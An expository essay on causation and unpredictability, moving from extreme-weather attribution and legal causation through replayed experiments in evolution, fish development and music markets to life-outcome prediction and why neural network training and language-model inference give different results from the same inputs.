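The climate scientist Myles Allen proposed the probability approach to extreme weather in a 2003 article on legal liability for climate change. Researchers run a climate model many times with present levels of greenhouse gases and many times without human emissions, and count how often each set of runs produces an event at least as extreme as the real one. If the probability of such an event is p₁ with present levels and p₀ without human emissions, the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − p₀/p₁. Because the researchers set the gas levels themselves, the comparison is unconfounded. Hannart and colleagues point out that the fraction then equals PN, the probability that emissions were a necessary cause of the event, provided that emissions never prevent such an event.

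They apply this to the European heatwave of 2003, which they define as a summer at least 1.6 °C warmer than normal across the continent. They assume that such a summer comes once in 125 years with human influence and once in 1,250 years without it, which gives PN = 0.9 and PS = 0.007. They picked these values from wide, overlapping ranges, so the results only illustrate the method. But the distinction between PN and PS answers the common objection that nobody can attribute a weather event to any one cause because every event has many. Emissions, like the distant gunshot, can be necessary for an event without being sufficient for it.

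The answer also depends on how one describes the event. If the question is why at least one such summer occurred in 200 years, the same yearly probabilities give a chance of about 0.80 with emissions (1 − (1 − 0.008)²⁰⁰) and about 0.15 without them. PN and PS are then both roughly 0.8. Hannart and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation unrealistically treats the climate as constant for two centuries.

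A much more detailed description causes a different problem, because nearly everything then passes the but-for test. Emissions were almost certainly necessary for a heatwave that matched this one's temperature in every street at every hour, but because of sensitive dependence, so was nearly everything else that had disturbed the air in earlier years. The test is informative here only because scientists describe the event loosely enough that most such disturbances don't affect whether it happens.

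World Weather Attribution, an international network of scientists, used probabilities of this kind in a July 2026 study of that year's drought in Europe. *Climate crisis-driven heat intensifies Europe's drought, scientists say* (Dayanç, 2026) reports that climate change had made soil as dry as western Europe's between April and June about five times more likely, and soil as dry as eastern Europe's between January and June about 11 times more likely. If warming never prevents such dry soil, these ratios imply a PN of 0.80 in the west and 0.91 in the east. They do not give PS, which also depends on how rare such droughts are. In the west, climate change had made the hot, dry air that drew moisture out of the soil about 80 times more likely, which implies a PN of almost 0.99. On these figures, warming was almost certainly necessary for the hot, dry air and probably necessary for the dry soil,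 which also depended on low rainfall.

### Taking the circulation as given

Shepherd (2016), in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution*, objects that the probability approach replaces the actual event with a class of similar ones. The original study of the 2003 heatwave even left that summer out of its data, to avoid the bias of choosing a case because it was extreme. Shepherd also doubts that climate models can reliably estimate how warming changes winds and storm tracks. Down To Earth's *What led to extreme rain that deluged the Western Mediterranean* reports that nine named storms hit Spain, Portugal and Morocco in about a month in early 2026. World Weather Attribution found that the heaviest one-day rainfall had become 36% more intense in the south of the region and 29% in the north since 1950, but climate models did not reproduce the trend.

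In the storyline approach, which Shepherd compares to accident investigation, researchers take the circulation (the pattern of winds and pressure) as given and ask what warming added. Let E be the extreme event and D the circulation that led to it. If E can happen only with D, then P(E) = P(D) × P(E | D), and for a small change in climate

change in P(E) ≈ P(D) × [change in P(E | D)] + P(E | D) × [change in P(D)].

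Storyline studies estimate the change in P(E | D), which depends largely on well-understood physics, such as the extra moisture that warmer air can hold. Without good evidence about the change in P(D), they assume it is zero. The probability approach is meant to include both changes, so its result can be no better than the model's estimate of how the circulation responds.

Researchers can apply the storyline approach with an ordinary weather model, for instance by repeating the forecast of a real storm over a cooler sea. Because weather is chaotic, almost any change to the conditions that produced an extreme storm is likely to produce a less extreme one, whether or not the change has anything to do with warming. A weaker storm over the cooler sea is therefore not enough to show that warming strengthened the real one. Shepherd suggests also testing a change in the opposite direction. He cites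 a study of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the United States in 2012, in which the simulated storm was slightly weaker in the climate of 1900 and substantially stronger in that of 2100.

Down To Earth's *Valencia floods* reports similar estimates for the floods that killed over 200 people around Valencia in October 2024, from a study published in February 2026. According to the study, warming since the late nineteenth century had made the rain over six hours 21% more intense and increased the area with more than 180 mm of rain by 55%. Without warming, the six-hour rain would have been about 17% lighter. Warming could account for a much larger share of the damage, because damage rises steeply once a river overflows.

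These figures describe how warming changed a particular storm, which is closer to what people usually want to know than a change in probability is. But they do not show whether the storm would have happened without warming. Warming could make a storm wetter while making the circulation that produces it rarer, and a study that took the circulation as given would measure only the extra rain.

Some disasters have no obvious set of similar events to compare them with. In August 2026, rock and ice fell from a mountain in Nepal and sent a flood down the valleys below. Down To Earth's *Climate change likely intensified Nepal’s cascading flood disaster* reports that World Weather Attribution concluded that the geology controlled where and how the slope failed, while warming may have made it less stable. So geology may explain why this slope collapsed rather than another, and warming may help explain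 why it collapsed at all.

### General and specific causation in court

Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused this claimant's disease. Epidemiologists can often settle general causation by comparing groups of people. To prove specific causation, a civil claimant usually has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the disease.

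Tian and Pearl note that courts have often accepted a relative risk above 2 as proof, which means that people with the exposure get the disease more than twice as often as people without it. If RR is the relative risk, p₁/p₀, and the comparison is unconfounded, then

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR.

The right-hand side is greater than one half whenever RR is greater than 2, so this "doubling of risk" rule is a sound basis for accepting claims, but not for rejecting those that fall short of it. With a relative risk of 1.5, for example, PN is at least one third, but it could be as high as 1 if the exposure also protects some people.

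In the late 1980s the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a more basic objection, that population data do not identify an individual's probability of causation even when there is no confounding. One reason is that an exposure may bring an illness forward instead of adding a new case. For example, two people might fall ill at 60 and 70 without an exposure, and at 50 and 60 with it. The exposure may have brought each illness forward by ten years, or it may have brought the later illness forward by twenty years and left the other person unaffected. In large groups made up of such pairs, researchers would find the same ages of onset either way, although the exposure harmed everyone in the first case and only half of them in the second. Everyone eventually falls ill with or without the exposure, so the relative risk of ever getting the disease is 1, and a court that relied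 on it would compensate nobody.

This does not contradict the formula for PN, which treats an illness as either happening or not. As with the heatwave, the answer depends on whether the event to be explained is falling ill at all or falling ill at a particular age.

Even a correct value for the probability of necessity (PN) describes a group. If PN is 0.75 for 100 workers with the same illness, the exposure was necessary for about 75 of the illnesses, but a court could not tell from PN which ones. Under the civil standard of "more likely than not", all 100 workers would win, including about 25 whom the exposure did not harm. If PN were 0.4, all 100 would lose, including about 40 whom the exposure harmed.

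Evidence about how an individual case unfolded can sometimes identify its cause better than population figures can. If Suzy and Billy both threw rocks at a bottle, a film that shows whose rock hit it settles who broke it. The syphilis bacteria in the brains of patients with paresis are similar evidence, because they are a trace of the cause. But many causes leave no such trace. A tumour caused by an exposure may look exactly like one that would have grown anyway, and then population figures may be the best evidence available.

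## How much do outcomes differ when the same process is repeated?

Population figures combine cases that differ in countless ways. Running a process several times from the same start tests more directly how far the mechanism and starting state determine the outcome. The controlled conditions were enough to determine the outcome if every run ends the same way, but if the runs end differently, either chance affected the process or the starts differed in something that nobody controlled. Weather forecasters run a computer model repeatedly, as an ensemble. Other researchers have repeated the evolution of bacteria, the development of fish and the rise of hit songs. Nobody can repeat a human life, so sociologists compare people with similar records.

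### Replaying evolution

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing it and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes his prediction that any replay would follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, argues in *Evolution* that evolution is predictable, citing convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. For example, bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a motor that turns a whip-like tail. Convergence is good evidence for the pattern prediction that some designs would recur in a replay. Gould could accept that prediction and still doubt that a replay would produce human beings.

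Gould called evolution contingent, and the philosopher John Beatty pointed out that he meant two things. One is that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes. The other, which *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* calls causal dependence, is that the outcome depends on what happened earlier. Gould's thought experiment of replaying the tape of life illustrates the first meaning, because the replay starts from the same point. But *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* quotes a definition from his book that is closer to the second, that a major change at any step would have altered the final result. A process can be contingent in only one of these senses. Under Rule 30, for example, every run from the same starting row ends identically, but changing one cell in that row can change the result a thousand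 rows later.

In evolution, causal dependence can arise because mutations interact. If a mutation helps only cells that already carry another one, what a population can evolve next depends on what it has evolved so far. The results may still be repeatable, because populations that all acquire the same first mutation can all benefit from the second. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both strong similarity between separate populations and frequent dependence on earlier mutations.

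### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Richard Lenski began the best-known test in 1988 with twelve nearly identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each day, his group moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can revive later.

Much of what followed was the same in all twelve flasks. The cells became larger, grew faster on glucose (their main food), and lost the ability to live on another sugar, ribose. But the broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After 15 years, cells in one population evolved the ability to use it. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that no other population had done so after 30 years.

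The two likely explanations were that the change needed an extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time, or that earlier mutations in that flask had made the change possible or more likely. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by reviving frozen cells from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. More than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor produced no citrate user, and neither did cells from the first 15,000 generations. Cells from later samples evolved the ability significantly more often. Blount's group inferred that some preparatory mutation had appeared by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before the bacteria first used citrate.

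So the outcome depended on history, which is Beatty's second sense of contingency. It was also contingent in his first sense, because most replays failed even when they started from the late samples. A complete record of the preparatory mutations would explain why this population could evolve citrate use, but not why one replay succeeded and another from the same frozen sample failed.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the emphasis on history. In 2016 their group selected directly for bacteria that could live on citrate and obtained some in as few as 12 generations. This is strong evidence that the ability is not hard to evolve where it brings a large advantage. It does not refute the replays, which measured how likely the change was under Lenski's daily routine. Both results fit Leon and colleagues' argument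 that the population had to keep its capacity for the change until competition from other useful mutations had died down.

The citrate case's main weakness is that it rests on one event in twelve populations. The flasks also leave out most of what Gould had in mind, such as asteroid impacts and changing climates. How much outcomes differ can also depend on what one compares. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that a virus population's history affected its genes but not its observable traits, so a biologist who looked only at the traits would have called the outcome repeatable.

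### Identical fish

The Amazon molly is a small fish that reproduces by cloning, so a mother and her daughters have the same genes. In 2017 David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf separated mollies on the day they were born and raised them in tanks that were as alike as possible. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the fish developed lasting differences in behaviour. These differences were about as large among fish raised alone as among those that had spent time with others.

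Neither genes nor any deliberate difference in upbringing can explain why one of these fish behaved differently from another. Bierbach's group suggested that individuality might be an unavoidable and perhaps unpredictable result of development. But when Laskowski and colleagues tracked clonal mollies continuously from birth in a 2022 study, they found differences on the first day, so the fish may have differed before the experimenters took charge of them, for instance in how they developed inside the mother. Bierbach's experiment limits how much genes and controlled conditions can explain, but it can't separate chance in development from small causes that nobody measured.

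### Eight versions of a music market

A hit song also has only one history, and experts are notoriously bad at predicting hits. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) gave the same songs several histories at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

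The researchers used a song's share of downloads among people who saw no counts as a measure of its quality. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference in a song's share between two worlds and averaged it over all pairs of worlds. If *m*ⱼ is the song's share in world *j*, this is

u = average of |mⱼ − mₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k.

A song with 2% of the downloads in one world and 6% in another contributes a difference of 4 percentage points for that pair. These differences were larger between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. Popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first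 in one world and 40th in another.

In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs by popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Inequality and unpredictability both increased. The researchers attribute this to a stronger social signal, although part of the effect may have come from people trying the songs at the top of a list. A later experiment with 2,930 participants from a different background gave similar results.

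The researchers conclude that no amount of information about the songs or the participants could remove this kind of unpredictability. This holds for the information a record company might have, such as the tastes of a whole population. But each world had different people, who arrived in a different order. An observer who knew every person's taste and the exact order of arrival might have predicted the winner, much as Hayek's observer could predict a ball game from facts that nobody can collect. Unlike a real market, the experiment had no advertising, critics or friends to consult, and the researchers suspect that social influence is much stronger outside the laboratory.

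"Lockdown" came first in one world and did much worse in the others, although its appeal was the same in all of them. The early downloads that gave it a lead are therefore a better explanation of why this song succeeded rather than another. A critic in the world where it came first would probably have credited its appeal. In a real market nobody can see the other worlds, so people may never find evidence against a mistaken explanation of a hit.

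### The Fragile Families Challenge

A study of American families has followed thousands of children born in large cities around 2000, and researchers had used its data in more than 750 journal articles by 2020. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict how these families were doing when the children were 15. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The organisers withheld outcomes for other families and scored the predictions against them.

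The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the prediction) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means a prediction no better than guessing the average for the families whose outcomes the teams had seen. The best scores were about 0.2 for the child's school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for eviction, a carer's job loss, a carer's job training and the child's persistence, or "grit". A score of 0.2 means that the squared error was 20% lower than from guessing the average, so the typical error was only about 11% lower, since √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

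Complex methods helped little. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

The scores for yes-or-no outcomes need careful interpretation because, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out, R² is hard to compare between outcomes that differ in how common they are. Only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose that half of all families had a 2% chance of eviction and the other half a 10% chance. A model that predicted every family's true chance would have an R² of less than 0.03, even though it would identify a group with five times the risk of the other, which could be very useful to a housing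 charity.

Salganik and colleagues ask how researchers could have learned so much from these data and yet predict so little. One answer is that researchers understand less than they thought. A second is that understanding can mean good descriptions or knowledge of average effects, which don't require accurate predictions about individuals. A third is that existing theories are correct but omit the reasons why lives are hard to predict. The second answer is right about average effects, for the same reason that knowing a drug's average effect, in Holland's sense, reveals little about one patient, but it doesn't help a social worker who has to decide about one child.

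### Two kinds of prediction error

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They concentrated on children whose grades had been much better or much worse than the best entry predicted. They also divided prediction error into two parts. Let X be everything recorded about a child, Y the child's grades and f(X) the prediction. The expected squared error is then

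E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among people with the same recorded features. No method can do better than predict the average for such a group. The second term is the learning error, which is how far the prediction is from that average.

Suppose that half of the children with the same record have an average grade of 2.0 and the other half have 4.0. The best prediction for each of them is 3.0, which is always off by 1, so the irreducible error is 1. If a model trained on too few cases predicts 3.5, the squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25. They average 1.25, of which 0.25 is learning error.

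Lundberg and colleagues found three sources of irreducible error. First, some important events happened after age nine, when the last data were recorded. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but she began to struggle at school after her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because that term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to this. Second, some facts could have been recorded by age nine but weren't, such as the neighbour who got a girl called Lola ready for school each morning. Third, some survey answers were too coarse. Hennessey chose the lowest option, "not very close", to describe her relationship with her mother, but the interview revealed physical fights and nights when her mother put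 her out of the house.

These interviews are also evidence that an outcome nobody predicted can have causes that investigators find later. Charles's case is the most convincing, because his grades fell when he moved downstairs and recovered after he moved back. The other cases are weaker, because many children lose a parent without dropping out of school, and an interviewee who knows the outcome can easily find an event that seems to explain it. The researchers hid each child's grades from the main interviewer but could not hide them from the families.

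The irreducible error is irreducible only for a given list of features. If someone had recorded where Charles did his schoolwork that term, part of the error would have disappeared. Data on more people reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Recording more about each person reduces the irreducible error, but it can increase the learning error because there are more possible combinations of features. Even if each of the Challenge's 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be about 10³⁸⁹⁶ possible records, and the teams had 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. An expert might choose 1,000 variables and allow only pairs of them to interact, but the model would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate.

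### Larger records and newer models

Government registers contain far more people than any survey. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network called life2vec on Danish records of jobs, income, addresses and hospital visits. The network treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of tokens. From records for 2008 to 2015, it predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would survive the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, 11% better than the other methods the paper tested.

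Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* gives life2vec's accuracy as more than 78%, but that figure means little unless we know how many of the people tested had died. If 2% of a group die, a forecaster who predicts that everyone will live is right 98% of the time and identifies none of the deaths. The study did find that life2vec beat this kind of guess. Salganik, who led the Challenge, told the magazine that it was still hard to tell how good the predictions were.

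Savcisens and colleagues present their result as evidence that, in contrast to the Challenge, accurate predictions about individuals are possible. The comparison is loose because the outcomes, periods and scores all differ. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, they examined five people who had died although the model rated their risk as very low. Two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. A scan might have revealed the cancers in time, but it is hard to say what anyone could have measured years before the accidents to predict them.

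A more recent model needs much less data. For *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) took a language model trained on ordinary text and trained it further on about 65,000 life histories from a German survey. Given a history cut off at a random point, it predicted the next type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It got both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, against 15.0% for XGBoost, so the improvement is mostly in timing. Some events are easy to predict. The start of military service, for example, is nearly always followed by its end. When the next event was a death, LifeSentence predicted it only 29.8% of the time, though this was almost three times as often as XGBoost.

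New kinds of information can also improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that language models analysing essays by British children born in 1958 predicted the children's abilities and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. A page of a child's writing may contain information that a survey with thousands of tick-box answers omits.

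### Does low accuracy prove a limit?

Poor predictions have at least three possible causes besides chance, and all of them can look the same in the data. One is a missing variable. In the example of the children with grades of 2.0 and 4.0, an unrecorded fact or a coin toss might decide which child gets which grade. Either way, the records would show identical children with different grades.

Another cause is a model that is too simple. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* explains that if a deterministic rule is too complicated for the learner to represent, the part it can't represent acts like noise. The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), is an extreme case. Each value exactly determines the next, but if you fit a straight line to a long sequence of values to predict each one from the one before, the best line is flat and its R² is 0. Fitting a quadratic curve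 instead would recover the rule from three pairs of values.

The third cause is too few cases. A researcher can check for this by training the same model on larger and larger samples. If its accuracy is still rising at the largest size, some of the error comes from the small sample. If the accuracy has levelled off, the model may have reached the irreducible error, or it may be too simple to use the extra cases.

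The teams in the Challenge used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and all of them predicted poorly for some families. This agreement is good evidence of a practical limit, that no better method was within easy reach in 2017. It doesn't rule out weak models or establish that the children's lives were unpredictable in principle, because all the teams had the same variables and the same few thousand families. They could all have been missing the same facts and learning from too few cases.

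Repeating a process avoids the problems of poor models and small training samples, because comparing outcomes, such as the same song coming first in one world and 40th in another, requires no model. Missing variables remain a problem, since different people visited each world and no two fish start out exactly alike.

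## Why can the same training method or the same prompt give different decisions?

Someone who trains a neural network can save its exact starting state, run the training again from there and change one thing at a time. Even so, training a network twice on the same data usually produces two networks that disagree about some individual cases. Sending a trained language model the same question twice may also produce different answers, even with the temperature set to zero.

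### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Training starts from random weights. The training program then goes through the examples in random order, a few at a time, and after each group it changes every weight w by the rule

w → w − εg,

where g is the slope of the error with respect to that weight and ε is a small step size. A number called the seed determines all the random choices, so a new seed means new starting weights and a new order of examples.

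The weights a model starts with can affect its decisions after training, even if it has only two weights. Suppose a model scores loan applicants by w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are two facts about the applicant. In the training data, a and b happen to be equal for every applicant, and the correct score is equal to both. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly. Since a = b, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Training from (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2), and training from (0, 0.6) ends at (0.2, 0.8). The two models give the same score to everyone in the data. But for a new applicant with a = 1 and b = 0, the first model gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.2, so a bank that lends to anyone scoring above 0.5 would accept her if it used the first model and reject her if it used the second.

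Disagreements also arise on cases that closely resemble the training data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one network 60,000 times to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as frogs and ships, and changed only the seed between runs. On average, the networks labeled 94.42% of 10,000 test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. Yet one photograph got the correct label in just 36.2% of the runs, and another in 60.7%.

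Networks trained with some seeds scored more than a percentage point higher than others, but this was almost entirely luck. Jordan split the test photographs into two halves and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on one half. On the other half, those networks beat the average by only 0.02 points. The variance in the networks' true quality was about 20 times smaller than the variance in their test scores.

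Overall accuracy is stable because the mistakes are nearly independent of one another. A network that labels the first photograph correctly is no more likely than others to be right about the second. If eᵢ is the share of runs that get photograph i wrong, the number of mistakes per run then has a variance of

e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂) + … ,

which comes to about 210 for Jordan's networks. The same sum is also the number of photographs, on average, that one run gets wrong and another gets right. A typical run makes about 558 mistakes, so a second run would avoid some 210 of them and make about 210 others instead.

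When two runs of the same training method produce networks with the same error rate, the share of cases on which they give different labels is in practice nearly equal to that error rate, although they could in principle make identical mistakes or entirely different ones. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) traces this to calibration, which here means that when 80% of the runs choose a label, that label is correct about 80% of the time. Suppose 80% of the runs label each photograph in a group as a cat and 20% label it as a dog, and 80% of the photographs do show cats while the rest show dogs. Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A single run is wrong if it labels a cat as a dog or a dog as a cat, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 0.32.

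It is hard to say which random choice is responsible for a particular mistake. Jordan lists earlier studies that reached conflicting conclusions about whether the starting weights or the order of the examples matters more. In one of them, Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen found that changing a single bit in the starting weights produced as much disagreement as changing everything, which suggests why the conclusions conflict. Jordan confirmed this finding, although the result depended on the length of training. If any change is enough, asking whether the weights or the order caused a mistake has no useful answer.

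Unlike the decay of a uranium nucleus, a training run with a fixed seed and exactly repeatable arithmetic always ends the same way. Something in the run's history therefore explains why its model mislabelled the photograph when another run's model did not, but that cause may be spread over millions of weights and thousands of updates. The most useful short answer is probably the statistical one that this method labels photographs of that kind correctly only about a third of the time.

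A. Feder Cooper and colleagues studied models that make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. They measured how often two models trained on different random samples of the same data make the same prediction about a person. If a share q of the models predict yes, two of them agree with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q), which falls to one half when the models are evenly split. Cooper's group found that the models were so divided about some people that the decision was effectively arbitrary. A rejected person could ask for the reasons and get a correct account of how one model reached its score, without learning that another equally accurate model would have accepted her.

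### When the data leave the choice open

In the loan example, the data gave no reason to prefer one model over the other. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The procedure selects only for accuracy on such data, so which of these models it returns is arbitrary. The models may behave quite differently when people use them in other conditions.

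Developers already knew of another reason why accurate models fail in use. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict cancer in the training data, so any network trained for accuracy would have tended to use them. If all failures were like this, two networks trained in the same way would have the same faults. D'Amour and colleagues tested this prediction with stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen respect, such as the type of camera. Networks that differed only in their seed, or in another choice that didn't affect ordinary accuracy, got different results in all four areas examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

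Jordan found that networks trained with different seeds are almost equal in quality when the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, but also found large real differences between runs when the two sources differed.

Developers can partly fix underspecification. In the loan example, one past applicant with a = 1, b = 0 and a known correct score would determine both weights. D'Amour's group hopes that developers can build further requirements into training in a similar way, without losing accuracy. But developers have to know which requirements to add, and nobody can test every condition in which people will use a model.

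### Three sources of opacity in learning

Philosophers have mostly asked why trained networks are hard to understand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, ask instead why it is hard to understand how they learn. They compare training with complex natural systems and point out an important difference. A meteorologist has neither exact measurements of the air nor exact equations for it. The developer of a network has the data, the starting weights and the complete rule for changing them. Missing detail therefore can't be the main difficulty, and Stein and Raidl propose three other sources:

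- Training is sensitive to how the developer sets the starting weights. With one choice of random distribution a network may learn, while with a slightly different one it may never settle down. In one comparison, the choice changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points.
- There is feedback among the weights. The slope that determines how one weight changes depends on all the current weights, and every change alters the slopes for the next step. Nobody has a usable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop, so researchers run experiments and generalise from them statistically.
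- Training is sensitive to the data, including their order. Networks that see easy examples before hard ones may learn faster, or learn something different, and even experts often cannot foresee the effect.

They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a method without these features would no longer learn in the way neural networks do.

The argument is strongest on feedback, where it resembles the earlier discussion of processes with no known shortcut. Stein and Raidl do not prove that no shortcut exists, and they suggest that coarser descriptions of training might be easier to understand. Their evidence for sensitivity to the starting state is less direct. Sensitive dependence concerns tiny differences in that state, but they compare different recipes for drawing the starting weights, which affect every weight at once. The experiment with a single changed bit comes closer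 to testing sensitive dependence.

As an example of sensitivity to the data, Stein and Raidl cite a 2017 experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who altered one training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference. After retraining, the network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl are right that no one could have anticipated this effect by looking at the data. Koh and Liang did anticipate it by calculation, however, since they had used a tool called the influence function to design the alteration. They also retrained only the network's last layer, which is a much simpler process than training a whole network.

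### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

An influence function estimates how much each training example contributed to one prediction. A developer can test this directly with a but-for test, which removes the example, retrains the network and compares the predictions. Testing each of a million examples this way would take a million training runs.

Koh and Liang's method estimates the result without retraining. Suppose that training on n examples has found the weights with the lowest average error. Removing an example z shifts that lowest point slightly. If ∇L(z) lists the slopes of the error on z with respect to each weight, and H is a matrix that describes how sharply the average error curves in each direction, the weights move by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. The error on a test case x therefore changes by about

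∇L(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z) / n.

The formula can be checked on a simple model that predicts the average of its training data. Take 100 numbers with an average of 10, one of which is 30. If the error is half the squared distance, the slope for that number is 10 − 30 = −20 and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the number will change the average by −20/100 = −0.2. The average actually falls from 10 to 970/99, a change of about −0.202.

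The assumptions are much less safe in a large network. Training usually stops before it reaches a lowest point, and there are many low points rather than one. The formula also divides by the curvature, so it gives enormous results in directions where the error is almost flat, which are the directions that the data barely constrain. In the loan example, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the error unchanged, so H has no inverse. Programmers usually add a small constant to H to prevent this, but the estimates then depend partly on the constant.

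Samyadeep Basu, Philip Pope and Soheil Feizi tested the method in 2020. They found that its estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that they varied with the network's design and training settings. Juhan Bae and colleagues partly defended the method in 2022. They found that its estimates agree poorly with the results of retraining from scratch, but agree well with how the prediction would change if someone adjusted the finished network to give a training example less weight while keeping the network close to its present state. An influence score can thus be informative about the finished network without showing what would have happened if the example had never been in the data.

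Even actual retraining may not settle that. Suppose that removing one example lowers the share of runs that label Jordan's first photograph correctly from 36% to 35%. Researchers would need about 18,000 runs with the example and 18,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. They could instead train only twice with the same seed, but tiny changes can alter borderline labels, so removing almost any example might have the same effect. Shepherd raised a similar problem for storms, which tend to weaken with almost any change to the starting conditions. Influence estimates are therefore most convincing when an example has a large, consistent effect across many seeds, and least convincing for borderline cases, which are often the ones people dispute.

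### Different answers from one set of weights

At ordinary temperature settings, a trained language model's answers vary because software picks the tokens at random. The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token and the text should be the same every time.

Part of the reason is that computers round numbers. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of addition. Language models add up thousands of numbers, often in a format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

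*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He published at Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains that the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A server processes several users' requests together, as a batch. When the batch is small, some of the chip's processors would otherwise stand idle, so the software divides each long sum among several of them and adds the parts together at the end. With a larger batch, it divides the work differently. Many engineers had believed that the order of addition varied because the processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. The paper rejects this explanation because, in the calculations a language model needs to produce text, the chip normally adds in the same order each time if it has the same work to do.

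The resulting differences in the scores are tiny. They usually don't matter because one token is far enough ahead, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one scores highest. The model then continues from a different text, and everything after that point may differ.

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on 11 May 1918. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 cases and "New York City" in the other 8. He then rewrote the software so that it added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions came out the same. The rewritten software was slower.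 In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26.

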